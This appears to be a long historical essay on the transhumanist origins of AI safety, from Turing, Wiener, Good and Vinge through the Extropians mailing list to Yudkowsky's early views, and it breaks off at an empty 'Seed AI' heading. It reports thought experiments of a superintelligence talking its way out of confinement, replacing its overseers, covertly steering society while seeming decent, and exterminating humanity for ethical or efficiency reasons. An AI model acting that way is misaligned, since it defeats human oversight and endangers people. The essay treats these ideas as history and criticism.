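# The transhumanist origins of AI safety: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the early mailing lists on superintelligence

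## Transhumanism, AI safety and the ideas the mailing lists inherited

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the biological limits on human lifespan, health and intelligence. AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The part of the field with transhumanist roots deals mainly with very capable future systems, while some other researchers work on the faults of present ones. In the 1990s a few hundred transhumanists argued by email about machines more intelligent than people. Most of them wanted such machines soon. A few came to think that the machines might wipe out humanity, and they founded or shaped the first organisations to work on that danger.

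According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the word "transhumanism" seems to have first appeared in a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, and Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, wrote the first definition in the modern sense. Transhumanists hoped for longer lives from anti-ageing medicine and better memories from drugs. Some favoured cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Some looked forward to uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. Superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, was another transhumanist idea, but not one that every transhumanist had to accept. Bostrom notes that they disagreed about whether AI would bring any sudden change.

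Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher born in 1973, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught American writer and AI theorist born in 1979, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its explanation of the institute's purpose with an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

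### How an email list worked

An email discussion list in the 1990s was a program on a server with its own email address. Readers joined by sending the program a short command, and then received a copy of every message that any subscriber sent to the list. Replies kept the subject line of the message they answered, so an exchange formed a thread, and subscribers usually quoted the lines they disputed and wrote their answers underneath. Many lists kept archives on the web, where outsiders could read whole arguments years later.

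On a typical list, no editor or referee screened the messages. The owner might set rules of conduct and remove people who broke them, but a teenager's message reached the same inboxes as a professor's, often within minutes. Bostrom, a sympathetic participant, says that the quality of the postings was "varied (putting it mildly)", but that the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. Readers can check his account against the archives only in part. Most of the people in this history first met on the Extropians list, which opened in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, explains that the list's subscribers had agreed to keep the early posts private. Muehlhauser wrote that the public archive began in 1998, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader who had copied the archive found posts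 from 1996 and 1997. Even with that correction, the public archive does not cover the list's first years.

### Warnings from Turing and Wiener

The fear that machines might displace people is much older than the mailing lists. Muehlhauser traces it to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine before it was too late. Two warnings from the early computer age deserve more attention, because they came from people who understood computers, at a time when there was no transhumanist movement.

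In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing described how machines might learn. He thought they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species would still feel "greatly humbled". Turing called this a "new danger". In these passages he meant a loss of rank and control, and the only remedy he offered was switching off the power.

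The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat their own programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

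Wiener's argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its operators can follow, even if it is no cleverer than they are. The operators may understand what the machine is doing only after it has done it, so being able to switch it off is of little use, because they will not know in time that they should. He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. His graver example was a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere once the machine has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

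Wiener also saw a conflict in the wish for a perfect mechanical servant. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. The analogy relies on human slaves, who have interests of their own, so it is weaker than the bottle factory example, in which the machine does exactly what its owner told it to do.

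### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. His paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is mostly about how a machine might represent meaning and recall information. The argument that made it famous takes up one short passage:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
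2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

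The definition and the remark about design are hard to dispute, but the explosion does not follow from them. A machine that beats every human engineer can design better machines than human engineers can, but it may not be able to design one better than itself, and even if it can, the improvements may shrink with each generation. If each generation brought half the gain of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, however many generations followed. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this, and the passage contains no reason to expect them.

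In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton, and then teaching it how it was built and asking it for a better model. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain above a certain size might become too hard to organise, but he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He guessed 1978 for the date, but by 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

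Good's proviso about docility is odd because he wants the machine to explain how people can control it, so they would have to trust it before they could control it. He never treated the matter fully, but he kept returning to it. In a 1959 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he no longer thought the power switch was a reliable safeguard. He suggested that a clever enough machine could recommend who should operate it, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

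Yet the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expressed both hope and fear, and later writers could draw on either. Bostrom's history of transhumanism quotes the famous passage but stops just before the proviso. The omission doesn't mean much, since Bostrom was by then writing about human extinction elsewhere, but a reader who knew Good only from such quotations would think he was simply an enthusiast.

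### Drexler and Moravec

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The book is about molecular nanotechnology, which means building objects by putting atoms and molecules in chosen positions. Its central device is the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares to a factory smaller than a living cell. In Drexler's description, conveyor belts inside the assembler carry parts between tiny machines, while arms on the outside build copies of the whole device. An advanced assembler of a million atoms might have as many as ten thousand moving parts.

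Assemblers that could copy themselves could multiply until there were enough to build almost anything, but this ability also made them frightening. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells could out-compete real ones and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. The broader danger that runaway replicators might convert the living world into copies of themselves became known as the "gray goo problem". The chemist Richard Smalley later asserted that non-biological assemblers of this kind were impossible. In 2005, Bostrom sided with Drexler on the published arguments, although he admitted that mainstream nanotechnologists wanted nothing to do with Drexler.

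The book mattered to the mailing lists in two ways. It described a technology that could serve other transhumanist hopes. Bostrom mentions tiny robots that might take a brain apart and record it for uploading, or repair the bodies of cryonics patients. The book also came with a plan of action. In the same year, Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, a small private organisation, to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use, although the technology did not yet exist.

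The circle was small. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and Hans Moravec reviewed it in *Technology Review* (1986). Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published his own book, *Mind Children*, two years later. He wanted to go ahead with intelligent machines even though he accepted that they "threaten our existence", since machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with humans.

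His reason, in the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, is that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some larger accident will sooner or later destroy any culture that stands still. Bigger and more competent cultures can deal with bigger accidents, and bigger accidents are rarer, so a culture that grows quickly enough has some chance of lasting forever. The mathematics is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of destruction is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance of surviving forever is then about 81 per cent, whereas it is zero if the risk stays at 10 per cent a century.

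The calculation leaves open who survives. Moravec wrote of "our culture", and he was content for machines to carry it on. Someone who cares about living people or their grandchildren may answer that replacement by machines is also a danger, like the asteroid. Much of the later disagreement among transhumanists was about whether to accept Moravec's trade-off.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, read all of these people. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave the subject its most popular name. By "the Singularity" he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and the old models of the future stop working. Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in which the word came up, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary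 progress.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "awake" with it, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected one of these to happen within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

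The dates were based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so they depended on how much hardware a mind requires. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about this. Some put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 to 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50 to 66, well past 2030. Most of the participants agreed with Moravec, who had estimated that it would take ten to forty years. Vinge granted that if the larger figure was right, hardware progress might level off before closing the gap, and the Singularity might never come.

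He was much surer that no one could prevent it. He argued that automation brings such advantages in business, war and even art that a government that forbids it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, and examining what they produced before using it. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge considered this the mild case because the prisoner is only a faster human mind, which he called "weak superhumanity". A mind of a better kind would be even harder to confine.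 To illustrate the difference, he suggested that nobody would expect a dog's mind to reach human insight, even if it ran very fast for a thousand years.

The thought experiment is persuasive if the prisoner wants to escape. Vinge did not show that an artificial mind would want to, so Wiener's question about purpose is relevant again. Vinge's argument against built-in rules was economic. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour machines without them. That depends on how much the rules would reduce the machine's ability, which he did not estimate.

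Vinge thought that if neither prevention nor confinement worked, the result could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, since minds equal to human ones might survive as components of larger systems. He had hoped that connecting people to computers would be safer than pure AI, but in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, he admitted that he could not be sure. Enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with millions of years of evolved aggression behind them, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, but he did not know which ones to choose.

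### What was missing in 1990

The Extropians list was already two years old when Vinge wrote his essay, and its subscribers would debate him in 1998. Even before the essay, there were many ideas to draw on in 1990. Good had asked in 1970 for "an association" to consider ultraintelligent machines, and had hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Neither Muehlhauser's timeline nor Bostrom's history mentions any organisation that took up the request. This doesn't prove that none did, but both men were insiders looking for predecessors and had good reason to name one. The Foresight Institute came closest, but it focused on nanotechnology. Bostrom writes that the futurist groups of the 1970s and 1980s, which worked on life extension, cryonics or space colonies, were often isolated from one another.

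There was no agreed vocabulary either. Wiener wrote about the purpose put into a machine, and Good about its docility and motivation. Both were asking how to make a powerful machine pursue what people want, but they shared no term for the problem, so a reader of one could easily miss the other. The terms "Friendly AI" and "existential risk" were still about a decade away.

No one had a research programme on the danger either. Wiener had said that human understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, but he gave no method for achieving this. Good had identified motivation as the thing to watch, then returned to statistics. Anyone who wanted to work on the problem in 1990 would have had to find these scattered pages and then someone to discuss them with.

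## The Extropians and their mailing list, 1988–1998

Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, started the magazine *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988 with a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and covered life extension, machine intelligence, uploading and schemes for new kinds of society. Deku-shrub, a transhumanist who has tracked down most of the issues up to 1996, gives an early title as "Extropy: Vaccine For Future Shock". "Future shock" was Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress caused by too much change too quickly. Neural's catalogue entry for a 1993 issue, *Extropy n.2*, lists an article by Moravec called "Pigs in cyberspace" and one on electronic cash by the programmer Hal Finney.

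More recalls, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that he and another graduate student started the Extropy Institute "with no money". The email list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. By 1997 the Institute's website had replaced the paper magazine.

### The Extropian Principles

"Extropy" was the members' word for what they wanted more of, such as intelligence, vitality and the capacity for growth. The definition comes from the list's welcome message, which its manager, David McFadzean (1996), reposted on 4 October under the heading *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. The message includes Finney's summary of five principles that More had identified: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. "Spontaneous order" is a term from free-market economics for order that arises from many people's voluntary choices without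 a central plan. Finney explained that Extropians reject outsiders' limits on what they can do or become.

Many subscribers called themselves libertarians. The reading list included David Friedman's guide to "radical capitalism" alongside Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children*. The mailing list also had a private legal code, with the administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. McFadzean described the mailing list as a place for new ideas and "not as a forum for debating the basics". Members would refute, and eventually ignore, anyone who argued for socialised medicine or for a natural death at sixty. But Finney added that Extropians were not dogmatists, and that they should discuss practical problems now to find solutions.

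The message lists AI among the members' interests without suggesting that it might be dangerous, though these rules didn't stop members from worrying about it. People who thought the whole enterprise unwise had little reason to stay, so some of the list's optimism was due to who had joined.

### Who wrote, and what survives

The early posts were private, and they may also be lost. On 3 August 1996, when the public archive was a couple of weeks old, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive of the first five years existed. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria when he learned of it. The comparison may be overstated, but the missing years include the list's first response to Vinge's 1993 essay.

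*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post that introduces a search tool for the surviving archive, counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages over twenty years with the successor list. Its list of well-known members, taken from Wikipedia, includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler, Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Three others on it, Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, worked on digital money. Max More has since claimed that Finney and other Extropians created Bitcoin, whose inventor used a pseudonym. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of computational neuroscience, was another frequent contributor.

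AI was one of many subjects on the list. In August 1996 Eugene Leitl complained that technical discussion had disappeared, and More (1996, *Extropians list archives*) replied that the topics varied a good deal over time, from physics and neuroscience to philosophy and culture.

### Could anyone control such a machine?

Some members had thought about a machine that deceives people. In a thread called *Thinking about the future*, a subscriber imagined that an AI a million times faster than any human brain might steer a whole society through subtle, reasonable-seeming suggestions while looking like "a perfectly decent machine". Eric Watt Forste (1996) replied on 3 September 1996 that he had no doubt that such a superintelligence could do this, though he did not know whether one was possible.

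This case is harder than that of Vinge's prisoner, who had to talk his way out of a locked house. The machine in this thread is already free and everyone trusts it, so people who judged it by its conduct would find nothing wrong.

On 2 July 1998, list members discussed built-in rules in another exchange, *Re: The AI revolution*. They started from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Hara Ra (1998) pointed out that Asimov had invented the laws to create conflicts for his plots, and asked what a robot would do if it could save a hundred people only by killing one. Hara Ra's answer was that it would probably freeze, which was the worst choice of all. Sandberg (1998) thought Asimov's greatest success was showing how three simple, logical rules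 could have very complex and unexpected results.

Brent Allsop (1998) proposed doing without special laws for robots. He argued that they should follow the same law as people, which is to do the best possible, and that they could work out by reasoning that one death is better than a hundred. "But what is best?" Sandberg replied, arguing that someone would have to supply the robot with valuations before it could reason this way. Wiener had made the same point about purpose. In Allsop's example, the robot can prefer one death to a hundred only after someone has decided that it should count deaths.

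Another message in the thread, which Hara Ra quoted, raised the practical difficulty that people would feel safer with a robot that could not harm them than with one that might do so for the best, "due to some obscure twist of logic". In another reply, Hara Ra denied ever having said that Asimov's laws had any use for practical robots.

A few posts out of 130,000 show that some members had such worries before 1998, but not how common the worries were. The welcome message of 1996 is better evidence of the general mood than any single post, because it introduced the list to newcomers, and it is hopeful throughout. Members probably knew the danger as a topic for argument but did not organise around it.

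### Hanson's economics of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, an early article in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level AI. He described how machine minds might displace people without malice or faulty programming. He compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who could model small units of the brain might copy a whole mind without a theory of how it thinks.

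Hanson expected a sharp transition, because uploads could multiply quickly and cheaply. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, while a copy of a trained upload needs only another computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload earns $50,000 a year and costs $1,000 a year to run. Whoever makes a second copy gains $49,000 a year, so copying continues until the extra workers have pushed the wage down close to $1,000, which is too little for anyone with a human body to live on.

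Hanson argued that natural selection would favor uploads who accepted low pay. Those who valued life even when it was hard or short would make many more copies of themselves than those who refused to live on such wages, and would soon be the majority. He thought that wages would fall while total wealth rose, so everybody could do better.

In Hanson's upload economy, a person with shares or land might grow rich, but a person who lived by wages and owned nothing would need gifts, taxes or charity. Either way, people's safety would depend on the uploads continuing to respect human property. The uploads would at least start with human motives, because they would be copies of human beings, but Hanson wrote that selection would then change those motives.

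### The 1998 debate on Vinge

By 1998, Hanson thought that thousands of conversations about the Singularity had wandered too widely to test the idea. As *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes, he responded by asking 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. He collected 13 replies, obtained Vinge's answers to them, and then opened the debate to the whole Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. He had announced the discussion to the list on 17 August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998).

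The 13 were Hanson, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and four others from the transhumanist circle: Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Hanson had also invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, but none of them commented.

Hanson's comment addressed how fast a machine could improve itself, a step that Good had left unargued. If an engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and the task never gets harder, each round takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 101 months in total, so intelligence becomes infinite in under nine years. But if each round is 1 per cent harder than the last, every round takes a month and growth is steady. If each is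 2 per cent harder, progress slows down.

Hanson thought that tasks do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet the pace of improvement in computer chips had not accelerated. He also argued that a faster mind need not permanently speed up growth, because a fall in the cost of thinking raises output once, and growth may then return to its old rate. Still, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had argued from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.

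More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that a sudden leap to superintelligence would follow. Human scientists already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and have not managed to raise it. He added that even a superintelligence would need experiments, money and the help of slower people and companies. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. His comparison with human scientists is weaker than it looks, since nobody can copy a good scientist a million times or edit her brain. More did consider millions of fast minds working together and conceded "impressively swift improvements", but he still expected no sudden break.

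Vinge replied that he expected a very fast transition, mostly by analogy with past progress, though he wished for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He also described a scenario in which no Singularity happened. Software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of power adds the same small amount. A thousandfold increase, about ten doublings, would then bring only ten such steps. Vinge would bet on this outcome if engineers went on building large systems in the ordinary, deterministic way, but he thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods.

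In 15 list posts that Hanson later published, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) turned to evidence about what sets the rate of progress. Hanson noted on 7 September that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied the same day that the total power of computers might still be too small to matter next to that of all human brains, but would exceed it within decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double every two years, which is very fast but perhaps not what Vinge meant.

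In an essay, Yudkowsky had calculated how quickly computers would improve if they did the research that made them faster. If they took two years to double their speed, the next doubling would take one year, then six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings would take four years. On 18 September Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930, yet the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback. He was confident for a different reason. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of more than human scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody could test this claim against economic history, and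 Yudkowsky had no working system to support it.

**Predicting what follows the Singularity.** Vinge had written that superhumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish don't understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can think abstractly and keep learning. Bostrom pointed out that if nothing after the Singularity were predictable, there would be no reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

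Finney criticised the comparison on different grounds. A butterfly cannot understand human society, he wrote, but it knows enough to flee from large animals, so people might also predict superhuman behaviour in the respects that matter to them. The example also supports the opposite conclusion, since a butterfly that can dodge a net has no defence against pesticide.

In response to criticism, Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", although he still leaned towards the stronger version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, said he was mostly satisfied and that timing was the main remaining issue.

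Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed outright about what a superintelligence would want, and the disagreement matters more to later AI safety than anything said about growth rates. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would have whatever values its creators gave it, and would not replace them with worthier ones once it became clever enough. He thought it might well see its whole purpose as turning the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build such a superintelligence". He mentioned that a machine might acquire unintended values by accident, but said this would take a serious mistake and did not discuss it further.

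Yudkowsky told readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He argued that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated humanity, he believed, they would have reasons that any of their victims would accept if made equally intelligent. He recognized that his argument assumed moral questions have true answers that reason can find, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they do not.

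He also thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI fixed goals, even for safety. A machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans, or take "serve" to mean "exterminate". He preferred an AI that held its goals only as long as logic supported them, and that would stop acting if the reasoning failed. He was right to warn that words can shift in meaning, but his remedy doesn't follow, because a machine whose reasoning has gone wrong may not detect the error and may keep acting. Bostrom, by contrast, explained why intelligence would not correct a bad goal, but treated bad goals as an unlikely mistake.

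Vinge admitted to feeling "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and said that this should make him careful. He noted that many successful ideologies have promised that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

The two-week discussion ended without agreement even on what the Singularity meant. Michael Lorrey argued on 16 September that it is a horizon that always stays in the future. That day Legg (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quoted a reply from a subscriber called den Otter, who said the first superintelligence would arrive at a definite time, perhaps thirty years off. Vinge sent a ranking of outcomes by likelihood, with a very sudden takeoff from networks of small computers first and no Singularity second. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not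 defend his views on dates and speed. On 20 September Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. These included whether people could understand a superintelligence, whether one would appear within decades, and whether the first uploads or human-level AIs would become much more intelligent.

### Reasons for confidence

Several debaters expected people to share in the gains from superintelligence because they expected it to arrive inside a market. Max More thought it would join the existing economy and have to work with everyone else. Sandberg appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by trading. He was writing about advanced and backward groups of people, but the principle would also cover machines. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or grow 100 sacks of grain, and a person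 can write one program or grow ten sacks. For each sack grown, the machine gives up one program and the person gives up a tenth of one, so both gain if they trade at half a program per sack.

The calculation assumes that the person keeps the field. A machine could take the land and grow ten times as much on it in the same hour, and comparative advantage gives the machine no reason not to. Libertarians were used to treating secure property as the foundation of a good society, but here it had to stay secure against a neighbour far stronger than the owner. Chislenko, who also hoped for a free market of minds, at least called for research on contract theory, secure communication and systems of many interacting agents, so that the future would have "sophisticated balancing mechanisms and safeguards".

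Other members did not expect to be on the weaker side. Max More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, and thought the most likely route was a closer union of people and machines. Sullivan wrote that progress does not leave behind people who keep up with new ideas. In this view, people turn into machines more than machines replace them. On 19 September Vinge questioned whether such a person would survive the change in any useful sense. He wrote that a child grows from a four-cell embryo, but nobody would describe the child as an embryo that has moved its horizon.

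Sandberg also doubted that any one group could use superintelligence to rule the rest. The United States had been unable to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence would probably also emerge among rival projects and early prototypes. Vinge replied by describing the case that frightened him most, in which two states each believe that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very big risks. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

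## Yudkowsky's case for reaching superintelligence quickly, 1996–2000

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, now best known for warning that AI may kill everyone, was trying to bring about superintelligence as early as he could. Growing up, he had wanted to explore the galaxy and to walk, as an uploaded mind, through the worlds of his favourite novels. Then he borrowed Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library, and read in it that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a kind of singularity" and the world will pass beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he immediately thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

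Within months, aged 17, he put an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", on the web. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians list on 18 November, he said he thought it was of interest to every human on Earth. He wanted to make clear that nobody can comprehend a being smarter than people, so discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

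### The halving argument

The essay opens with the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. In the lines quoted by the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, Yudkowsky changed this to a doubling every two years of work, and then to every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the worker experiences them. For human engineers, a subjective year is the same as a calendar year, but an AI whose computer becomes twice as fast does two years of thinking in one calendar year.

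That is why each doubling takes half as long as the one before once AIs as able as people do the research, and Yudkowsky's endless series of doublings fits into four years. After ten doublings the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and all the later doublings would happen in the last day and a half of the four years.

The calculation works only if research consists entirely of thinking. If each new generation of chips always took a month to manufacture, no doubling could take less than a month. Speed might still grow about four-thousandfold in a year, but it would never become infinite. Yudkowsky also assumed that each doubling needs no more work than the last, which Hanson disputed in the 1998 debate on Vinge.

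In the version the blog quotes, Yudkowsky compared the hardware trend with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2021, adding that he would "like to do it sooner". The 2021 date may not have been in the 1996 version, because he kept revising the essay, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is dated 27 May 2001.

That August a reader, Charles Hixson, applied the halving rule to ordinary hardware progress. Starting from a doubling time of 18 months, which gives a total of three years, he found that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the argument was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it applied only after AI had reached human ability. He still expected a rapid rise from that point, over a couple of weeks, because the AI would also improve its own software and take over more hardware.

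### Why superintelligence came before the choice of goals

Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a superintelligence came from an argument about goals, which he set out on 3 December 1996 in *Re: Singularity-worship*, after another list member had asked how he could be so sure of himself. He started with someone who crosses a room to fetch a tissue. The person wants the tissue to stop an itch, and wants to stop the itch because evolution made itching unpleasant. He argued that most such chains of goals end in one that evolution or upbringing supplied and nobody ever justified. He used "the Meaning of Life" to mean a goal that would justify itself, and he thought such a goal would be the same for every mind.

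Yudkowsky reasoned that a mind that questioned all its goals would search for this goal. He had not found it himself, so he made it his interim goal to find it through the Singularity. He expected superintelligences, which he called "Powers", to reason in the same way, and concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He therefore opposed building in anything like Asimov's laws, which he thought might backfire.

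But he wrote that the Powers would be ethical depending on whether the Meaning of Life could override their built-in goals, a condition he did not defend. A machine might understand which goal was justified and still pursue the one its makers had given it, just as people keep eating sugar even though they know evolution gave them the taste for it.

Two years later a subscriber, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked for the chain of logic behind all this. The reply that Yudkowsky sent in December 1998 comes to this:

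1. Begin with no goals and no values.
2. Either at least one goal has real value, or none has. If none has, every choice is equally good, so this possibility can't affect any decision. Act as if something has value.
3. Nobody yet knows what that something is.
4. A superintelligence could find out, and would then do what is right.
5. Creating a superintelligence is therefore worth doing, whatever the ultimate goal turns out to be.

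Yudkowsky assumed, as he had in his comment for the debate on Vinge, that moral questions have real answers. He now wrote that if they had none, he was free to do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if they did. On this view there was little point in choosing a superintelligence's goals for it, because whoever tried would be guessing at an answer that the machine could work out.

Step 2 is sound, but it only justifies ignoring the possibility that nothing matters. Let *p* be the probability that anything has value, and suppose that, if so, one action is worth 10 and another 5. Their expected values are 10*p* and 5*p*, so the first is better for any *p* above zero. But if human lives matter and a superintelligence disregards them, a great deal could be lost, and that possibility still affects which action is best.

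Yudkowsky ruled out that case at step 4, arguing only that he didn't see "anything else for a superintelligence to do" except what was right. This assumes that a mind intelligent enough to discover what is right will therefore do it, a premise he later rejected. He titled a 2008 essay about his early mistakes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

In his 7 September 1998 post describing his discovery of Vinge, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that people would survive them. He thought an ethical Power might take humans apart "for spare atoms" simply because that was efficient. He was willing to accept this because he reasoned that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.

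He also wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He saw this as an advantage because it let him weigh the arguments calmly. But if a 90 per cent chance of extinction would hardly have changed his plans, he had little practical reason to work out the true figure.

### Seed AI

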